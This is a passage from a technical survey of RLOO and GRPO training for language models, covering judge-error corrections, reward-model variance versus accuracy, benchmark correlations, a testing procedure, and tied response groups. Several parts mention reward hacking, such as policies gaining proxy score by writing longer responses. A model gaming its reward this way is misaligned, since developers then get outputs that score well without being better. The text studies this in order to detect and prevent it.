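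Zhu and Kang also tested five GRPO variants that might cope better when half the answer keys are wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained on clean data. One variant, Dr. GRPO, computes the same advantages as RLOO up to a constant factor, so RLOO probably doesn't protect against wrong answer keys either. A learned reward model's errors are more like wrong answer keys than random flips, because the model repeats its mistakes whenever the same kind of response comes up. We can therefore infer little from the random-noise results about how much reward model error RLOO can tolerate.

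### Correcting for known error rates

If one knows how often a judge errs, one can try to undo the effect on training. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward by

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

which on average equals the true reward. It needs both error rates, and when J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies the noise. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FNR. It multiplies the gradient term of a passing response by FNR and that of a failing response by FNR − 1, and the expected update then points in the same direction as with a perfect judge.

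RLOO gains little from either correction. Its baseline already removes the constant FPR, and dividing by J acts mostly like a higher learning rate, though it also restores the balance with the KL penalty and would matter if error rates differed between prompts. The forward weights equal the noisy reward minus the constant 1 − FNR, so using them amounts to REINFORCE with a fixed baseline, and RLOO's own baseline guarantees the same direction. In standard GRPO, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a backward correction applied to the rewards, so Cai and colleagues skip that step and pass the corrected values directly to the policy update.

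They report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under artificial and real judge errors, and that the forward version was more stable under heavy noise. They estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Zhu and Kang found no such benefit. With half the answer keys wrong, the forward correction did about as well as plain GRPO, even though they supplied it with the true error rates. The correction assumes that a judge errs at the same rate on every question, and wrong answer keys violate this assumption.

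Fixing the data was more effective than the forward correction. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and had one person correct each example and another check the correction. They found mistakes in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones, and the forward correction didn't reliably close this gap.

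## Testing a reward model before training

The harm from a reward error depends on the policy, so a useful test of a reward model has to use responses from the policy that will train on it. The test should measure ranking accuracy and also reward variance, which is how widely the model's scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. Low variance can slow training even when every ranking is right.

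### Accuracy and spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy on a prompt x as the probability that the reward model r and the ground truth reward r_G agree about the order of two responses:

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr_{y,y'}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on where the test pairs come from. On-policy accuracy uses pairs of responses that the current policy wrote, while off-policy accuracy uses pairs from another source, usually a preference dataset with responses from other models. During training, RLOO applies the reward model only to on-policy responses.

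Reward variance has two equivalent forms, where V is again the policy's average score on the prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - V)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Without the KL penalty, the average squared advantage in RLOO is k/(k − 1) times the variance of rewards among responses to the same prompt, so this variance measures the size of the advantages that drive the update.

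In the following example, a policy gives four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models score them.

| Response | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, but its variance is only 0.000125. Model B gets two of the six pairs wrong and has a variance of 0.17. The logit formula from the previous section gives the speed at which the true reward rises:

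$$\frac{dV_G}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_G(y)-V_G\big)\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

This comes to 0.0011 per unit of training time for model A and 0.0375 for model B, so training is initially 33 times as fast with the less accurate model. Model B is worse in the long run, because fully maximising its score leads to response 2, which has a true reward of 0.8, while fully maximising model A's score leads to response 1, which has a higher true reward.

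### Why low variance slows learning

Razin and colleagues prove that this slowness is general. Let t_γ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount γ. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. The reward on the left can be the proxy reward or the ground truth reward. The factor C depends on γ, β, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times as long.

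The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a single prompt, with a separate logit for each response and no KL penalty. The squared length of the gradient is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-V)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

so the slope of the objective is at most the square root of the variance. If the scores barely differ, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy.

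A flat start alone doesn't prove that training is slow, since the slope might increase quickly. But the variance can only grow if the probabilities shift, and they shift slowly when the gradient is small. In this setting the variance grows at a rate of at most 2Var^(3/2). With true rewards between −1 and 1, the expected true reward rises at a rate of at most √Var. Combining the two limits gives

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{1-e^{-\gamma}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}$$

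with the variance taken at the start. Razin and colleagues have a slightly sharper version of this bound. For real language models, which write token by token and share parameters between responses, they show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. The argument then goes through with the weaker exponent of −1/3.

The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training, and the bound can't be used to predict how long a run will take. The actual time can be far above the minimum because C includes a division by eight times the squared maximum length, which is about 2 million for responses of 512 tokens. Even in the small example, the sharper bound gives 8.7 units for model A to gain 0.1 in true reward, while model A's initial speed implies about 89.

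Multiplying all the scores by a large number to widen their spread didn't change Razin and colleagues' results in preliminary experiments. They argue that it also amplifies the noise in a gradient estimated from samples. The AdamW optimiser would cancel most of the effect anyway. In practice, what matters is the spread of scores within a prompt relative to the KL penalty, the noise and the spread on other prompts.

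### What follows for choosing a reward model

A corollary of the theorem is that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it rise fast. The accurate model's scores all lie within a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good response and orders nearly all the other pairs wrongly. The proof assumes a separate logit for each response and, for the fast case, a small KL penalty. Razin and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which some reward models work well and others poorly at almost every level of accuracy, and they don't conclude that accurate models are bad.

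It also follows that the best reward model depends on the policy. In the next table, the reward model again ranks every pair correctly, but only response 1's reward differs much from the others.

| Response | True reward | Score | Probability, policy P | Probability, policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
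| 4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The reward variance is 0.058 for policy Q and 0.0024 for policy P, which almost never writes response 1. Razin and colleagues construct two reward models and two families of policies with the same average true reward. One family trains quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second, and the other family does the reverse. A single leaderboard therefore can't rank reward models correctly for every policy.

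### The RLOO experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with responses. For the later stages, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, using 33,135 examples for the reward models and 8,284 for RLOO. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth reward in place of human judgement.

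The researchers trained five reward models that differed only in their data. The responses in the preference pairs came from the starting policy for 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0% of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The researchers also made a sixth reward model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance, by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

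Before measuring variance, they put all the reward models' scores on a common scale. They sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted the mean of each model's 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the table below is the share of the total that lies within prompts. The rest is variance between prompts, which the leave-one-out baseline removes.

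| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who checked accuracy only on UltraFeedback responses would pick the 0% model from the five, although it has the lowest on-policy accuracy and variance. In the experiments, reward models with this profile were poor at raising the true reward and tended to cause reward hacking.

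Each RLOO run used two responses per prompt, a β of 0.05 and six epochs, equal to three passes over the prompts. The researchers repeated each run three times. The next table gives the correlation between each property and the gain in reward after one epoch. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their order.

| Property | Proxy gain, Pearson | Proxy gain, Spearman | True gain, Pearson | True gain, Spearman |
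|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| On- and off-policy accuracy | −0.87 | −0.49 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy reward even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. ArmoRM, which supplies the true reward, has a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained models. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and in some cases fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also drifted less from the starting policy in reaching a given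 true reward.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only six reward models. The negative values for accuracy come largely from the artificial model, which combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so these runs can't separate the effects of the two. The artificial model is also a special case because its scores are shrunk on half the prompts. In RLOO, this nearly removes those prompts' influence on training, whereas GRPO would largely restore it by dividing by each group's standard deviation.

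Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four other settings with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the gain in true reward.

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, as above | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
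| Pythia-1B, other ground truth model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, other normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Variance alone reaches that threshold only in the first row. Its correlation with the proxy gain was much steadier, between 0.66 and 0.98. Variance predicts how fast the policy will raise the score it trains on, but this helps only to the extent that the score is correct. That would explain why the average of variance and accuracy does better in the table than either measure alone. In the third row the average is only negligibly better, because the reward models there had similar variances and no measure predicted much.

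In the setting in the last row, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts, which makes the average variance in the theorem equal for all six models. The original variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the proxy gain. The theorem alone can't explain this, so the proxy gain probably also depends on something else about the reward models, such as how the variance is distributed over prompts.

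### High variance with poor accuracy

A second set of RLOO runs used four public reward models and six starting policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest score of the four on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 90.9. GRM-Gemma-2-2B followed with 88.4, while RM-Tulu-V2-8B reached 74.5 and RM-Gemma-2B only 65.4. Training lasted two epochs, and ArmoRM again provided the true reward. The table gives the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks policies that the researchers fine-tuned, and "Instruct" marks Meta's finished chat models.

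| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

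RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy. But its on-policy accuracy was only 64 to 68%, compared with 70 to 76% for the others, and its gain in true reward was always the lowest or second lowest. A reward model with high variance but low accuracy moves the policy faster in a poor direction. On Llama-3.2-3B SFT, for example, RM-Gemma-2B raised the proxy reward by 0.870, about twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did, but it raised the true reward by less than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did.

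No reward model was best for every policy, as the second corollary predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT despite its modest benchmark score. But the model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, so the benchmark was useful here. Several of the other differences are too small to interpret, including all those in the last row.

The choice of algorithm may also matter. When Razin and colleagues repeated the runs on the three 1B policies with GRPO, the gain from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia-1B fell from 0.148 to 0.067, the worst result of the four.

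### Leaving out the harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy as a predictor by ignoring wrong rankings that are unlikely to hurt training. Their test examples consist of a preferred response y₊ and one or more rejected responses. Standard accuracy counts an example as correct if every rejected response scores below y₊. Harm-aware accuracy replaces that condition with

$$\max_{k}\, r(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\,r(x,y_+),\; \bar V(x)\,\big\}$$

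where V̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from samples. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the reward model gives the rejected response 0.5 and the preferred one 0.3. Standard accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response has a negative advantage and training will usually make it less likely anyway.

They trained four policies (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, OLMo-2-1B-SFT and Qwen3-1.7B-Base) with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using 13 reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and ran each combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in true reward than standard accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also led to lower regret, which is the percentage of the best available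 gain that the choice loses. For example, if the best reward model would raise the true reward by 0.30 and the chosen one raises it by 0.27, the regret is 10%.

Even so, no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to examples whose responses the policy is likely to write didn't consistently help. The trends were similar with another set of prompts, another ground truth model and a GPT model as the judge.

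A reward model can reach 100% harm-aware accuracy by scoring every response in the test set below the policy's average, however badly it orders them. Some of the errors this measure leaves out are serious, because a preferred response that scores below the average will lose probability. It is therefore best to report harm-aware accuracy next to standard accuracy, along with the number of errors left out.

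### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. The most detailed recent evidence on reward model benchmarks comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

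RewardBench 2 compares benchmark scores with two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, without any training. With 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever its variance, because the selection depends only on how the model ranks the responses.

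The results were different in training. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, not RLOO, using 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's lineage, matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 3 deliberately bad ones from the same lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
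| 2 from the same lineage, other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| 3 from a different lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

"Lineage" refers to the model from which the reward model's training started. The nine reward models in the first row span 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO span only 1.2 points, and the best PPO result came from a reward model that scored just 55.6. The three in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. They had the highest benchmark scores and the strongest best-of-16 results, yet barely improved the policy. The benchmark was useful for identifying very bad reward models but not for ranking the decent ones.

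The experiment is limited as evidence about RLOO because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline, and don't establish why lineage matters. In RLOO runs by Razin and colleagues, reward models from the Gemma and Llama families improved Pythia policies, although improvement was measured by ArmoRM's score rather than task performance. A mismatch between reward model and policy is a good reason to test more carefully with RLOO, but not to rule out the reward model.

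A later paper, *R-Align* (2026), reports the same gap between benchmark accuracy and training results. It compares two language-model judges with similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, code and instruction-following tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

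*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters using the same training recipe. Training with the largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, while training with the smallest tended to raise scores by making responses longer. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of the reward models overall, but susceptibility to reward hacking had more effect on the results of training.

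*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised preferences, claims a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks, though this claim comes from its own developers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the relation between accuracy and the resulting policy as poorly understood. Benchmarks are therefore useful for shortlisting reward models, but choosing among them requires tests with the actual policy.

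### A procedure

The steps below test a shortlist of reward models for a particular RLOO run. All but the last need only sampling, scoring and some labels.

1. **Sample from the starting policy.** Take several hundred prompts from the training set and sample about ten responses to each, with the same temperature and length limit as in training. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts and ten responses. These samples represent what the reward model will score in the first updates, but not what the policy will write after it has changed. They also miss rare responses. One with a probability of 1% appears among ten samples less than 10% of the time.

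2. **Normalise the scores.** For each reward model, subtract the mean of all the scores and divide by their standard deviation. Without this step, a reward model could appear to have high variance just because it uses larger numbers. Normalising doesn't make a reward model any better. If training will use the raw scores, convert β to the same scale when comparing models, since a given β weighs more heavily against small scores.

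3. **Measure the spread on each prompt.** Compute the variance of the ten scores for each prompt and look at the whole distribution as well as the average. In the artificial model of Razin and colleagues, half the prompts were almost flat, which the average alone would not reveal. Ten samples give only a rough value for a single prompt, with an error of around 25% in the standard deviation, but the average over 500 prompts is reliable. A low average warns of slow learning. No published threshold separates enough variance from too little, and a high value may reflect confident mistakes, as with RM-Gemma-2B. If the spread is low, read some of the responses to see whether the reward model fails to tell them apart or they really are alike, a problem for the next section.

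4. **Measure on-policy accuracy.** Pair up responses from the same samples and get labels from people or from a judge one trusts more than the reward model. With one pair from each of 500 prompts and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The five trained models of Razin and colleagues spanned only 7.3 points, so a test of this size can separate the best from the worst but not close neighbours. If the trusted labels are numerical, also compute the covariance between label and score within each prompt. It is large only when the scores are both well spread and right, and for equally likely responses it is proportional to the initial speed of the true reward in the formula above. In the first example it is 0.0045 for model A and 0.15 for model B. Razin and colleagues tested the average of variance and accuracy, not this covariance, so its predictive value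 for real runs is unknown. Both measurements are also only as good as the labels. A judge that shares the reward model's preference for long answers will confirm it.

5. **Read the top-scored responses.** RLOO makes these more likely, so an error among them matters more than one among the low scores. For each prompt, compare the highest-scoring response with one near the middle, and check whether the scores rise with length, formatting or stock phrases. For a few dozen prompts, sample a hundred responses or more, which brings up rarer ones with very high scores. This can reveal weaknesses that the starting policy already touches on. A clean result doesn't rule out others that the policy may find later.

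6. **Run a short pilot.** Train on a small part of the prompts with each of the remaining reward models, using the intended group size, β and learning rate. At regular intervals, have the trusted judge score new responses to prompts that the pilot doesn't train on. The pilot is the only step that tests the reward model, the policy and the algorithm together, and the low correlations of Shang and colleagues are a good reason not to skip it. A rising proxy reward is no evidence of success, since it also rose in the *R-Align* run that collapsed. A short pilot also favours reward models that work quickly. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, some of these pulled ahead of the ground truth reward in the first epochs and fell behind later, so the trusted evaluation has to continue through the full run.

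## Sampling the group: when responses are too alike to learn from

When the policy generates k nearly identical responses, even a perfect reward model gives RLOO almost nothing to compare. The extreme case is a tied group, in which every response gets the same reward. Ties are very common when the reward is pass or fail. Learned reward models seldom produce exact ties, but the slightly different scores they give near-identical responses may not reflect any difference in quality.

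### What a tied group does

If all four responses to a prompt score 1, each baseline is also 1 and every advantage is 0. Generating and scoring the responses still uses compute, but the reward contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

If the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in standard RLOO, a small update remains. Write c for the common score and ℓ_i for log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)). Each shaped reward is c − βℓ_i, the constant c cancels, and

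$$A_i = -\beta\Big(\ell_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j\Big)$$

If β is 0.1 and four responses are now 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, their advantages are −0.139, −0.046, 0.046 and 0.139. The update lowers the probability of the first two responses, which training has made more likely, and raises that of the other two. On average, this pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. If the four responses are identical word for word, their ℓ_i are equal and this pull disappears too.

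*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all responses in a group receive the same reward, only the separate KL term remains in the standard GRPO update. This term acts even when the responses are identical. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The KL term dominated the GRPO update on these problems, as the algebra predicts.

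### How often pass-or-fail groups tie

Let p be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt passes. The k responses are independent, so all of them pass with probability p^k and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of a tie is therefore

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate p | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
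| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.580 | 0.248 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.185 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.440 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.851 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the same formula to find the success rate below which most groups tie. Setting the formula equal to one half gives about 16% for groups of four, 8% for groups of eight and 4% for groups of sixteen. By symmetry, most groups also tie at success rates above about 84%, 92% and 96%, respectively.

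The average success rate over a dataset does not reliably predict how many groups tie. If the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average success rate is 50%. With k = 4, about 66% of groups tie, compared with 12.5% if it solved every prompt 50% of the time. Because the formula is convex in p, variation in difficulty can only raise the tie rate above the value computed from the average.

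Ties add noise and waste computation, but they don't bias the RLOO gradient as long as the average includes the zeros from tied groups. With p = 0.9 and two responses per group, 82% of groups are tied and contribute nothing. In the other 18%, the correct response gets an advantage of 1, although its true advantage is 0.1, and the incorrect response gets −1.

### Measured rates

Two student projects from a reinforcement learning course at Stanford measured ties in RLOO. Both trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and both sampled responses in groups of four. In the first project, the share of tied groups rose from about 22% at the start to about 60% after 100 steps. In the second, it was roughly half throughout. The second project's checker gave 0.1 points for a well-formed wrong answer, and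 in many groups all four responses earned that score. These are small studies of one task and one model size, and the first project ran each configuration only once.

Larger measurements come from GRPO, but they carry over to RLOO in one respect, because whether a given group ties depends on the rewards, not on the advantage formula. When Xu and Ding (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on competition-style maths problems in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the share of responses in tied groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. Of these steps, 58.8% produced ties, and the rate rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

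If every prompt had the same difficulty, a tie rate of 59% with k = 8 would require a success rate of about 94% or 6%. More plausibly, the policy nearly always solves some prompts and nearly always fails others. The tie rate might not follow exactly the same course in RLOO, because the two algorithms weight prompts differently and so change the policy differently.

### Near-ties under a learned reward model

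A learned reward model returns a continuous score, so two different texts almost never tie exactly. Take two summaries that are identical until one continues with "However" and the other with "But". They may score 2.31 and 2.28, and with k = 2 the RLOO update is

$$\tfrac12 (R_1 - R_2)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big)$$

The gradient from the shared opening is the same in both terms, so it cancels. The remaining gradient comes from the choice between "However" and "But" and from whatever follows. If the reward model arbitrarily favors one of the two words, the policy learns to favor it too.

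RLOO keeps such updates small because it doesn't rescale the 0.03 gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Gaps of 0.03 and 3 therefore both produce advantages of 1 and −1.

The same happens in larger groups. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality f_i plus noise ε_i with variance τ². The normalised advantage is then approximately

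$$\frac{(f_i - \bar f) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}}$$

Suppose the noise in the reward scores has a standard deviation of 0.05. On one prompt, the quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scores correlate almost perfectly with quality. On another, the responses are near-duplicates whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the correlation is about 0.2. RLOO's advantages are about ten times as large on the first prompt as on the second. GRPO's are equally large on both, so comparisons that mostly reflect noise count as much as those that reflect quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a consistent result, a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that, for a given amount of reward noise, is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

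*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division improved both win rates on chat benchmarks and response variety in experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. But the problem can return when developers add a small term to a pass-or-fail reward. *Learning When to Think* (2026) examines a discount that multiplies the reward by a factor γ for each reasoning token. With γ = 0.99999, four correct responses of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens receive rewards between 0.990 and 0.987. RLOO gives the shortest an advantage of 0.002, while GRPO gives it 1.34. The four responses would have tied without the discount, but with it GRPO trains on differences in length as strongly as it would on differences in correctness.

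RLOO protects against noise from near-tied groups only when groups with larger reward differences outweigh them in the same batch. If nearly every group in the run is a near-tie, AdamW scales the small gradients back up, and the policy takes normal-sized steps in a direction that is mostly noise.

### What else the division changes

For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. An RLOO update raises the success rate p itself. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with large groups instead raises (2/π) arcsin √p, a rescaled version that is steepest near 0 and 1. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore have more influence in GRPO than in RLOO. In GRPO runs with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the scaling factor was about 17% larger for the hardest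 prompts than for easy ones, excluding tied groups.

Removing the division doesn't always help. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With standard GRPO, 76% of outputs had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, and accuracy was about one point lower. With RLOO, too, a model trained on a sum of several rewards can probably fail to learn one of them, so it is worth tracking each separately.

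Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested how the algorithms behave when there is nothing to learn. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards, for which the true gradient is zero. Performance stayed flat with RLOO, but with GRPO it rose for one random seed and fell for another. They then used a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy already preferred, but plain REINFORCE did not.

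They attribute the drift to two GRPO heuristics, normalisation and clipping (the cap on how far probability ratios can move an update), without separating their effects. If both actions have the same reward distribution, the normalised advantages carry no information about which action earned them and average zero for each action. Normalisation alone can't cause the drift in that case, so clipping is the most likely cause. RLOO implementations that take several steps per batch and cap the ratio could also drift.

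Normalisation causes a bias if two actions have the same average reward but different reward distributions. Suppose action A always gets a reward of 0.1, while B gets 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. In a group with one of each, A gets the higher reward 90% of the time. GRPO gives A an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. RLOO gives it 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, which is correct.

### Do per-prompt baselines overfit?

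Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, make a broader objection, to both RLOO and GRPO. They argue that a response only has to score higher than other responses to the same prompt, so the policy overfits simple prompts, where varied rewards are easy to get, and fails to improve on complex ones. Their method instead normalises advantages over the whole batch and can work with one response per prompt.

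The paper's most striking evidence comes from a run on just 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on these problems and REINFORCE++ reached 71%, but on the following year's problems GRPO scored 0% and REINFORCE++ 2.5%. With 16 attempts per new problem, GRPO's success rate was 0.4% and REINFORCE++'s was 40%. On logic puzzles with eight characters, more than in any training puzzle, GRPO scored 20 and REINFORCE++ 36. The only direct comparison with RLOO is on a chat benchmark, where REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt and RLOO scored 44.6 with four.

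The evidence against the leave-one-out baseline is much weaker than the evidence against GRPO's normalisation. REINFORCE++ changes the baseline and the scaling together, so the 30-problem run can't show which change mattered, and it didn't include RLOO. Hu and colleagues' proof of bias applies to dividing by the standard deviation, which RLOO doesn't do. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the fault in this division is that it gives meaningless differences ordinary-sized advantages. Hu and colleagues warn that advantages "explode" in this case, but a normalised advantage can never exceed √(k − 1), or 1.73 for a group of four.

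The overfitting argument conflicts with the algebra. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so on average the updates still optimise the original reward. When the policy always solves a prompt, RLOO gives each response a reward advantage of zero, whereas a batch-wide baseline of 0.5 gives each one an advantage of 0.5 before scaling. Hu and colleagues' variant for complex tasks subtracts the group mean and uses the whole batch only for scaling. It averaged 24.1 on maths problems with a Python tool, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO, and they say subtracting the group mean makes training more stable.

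### Choosing the group size

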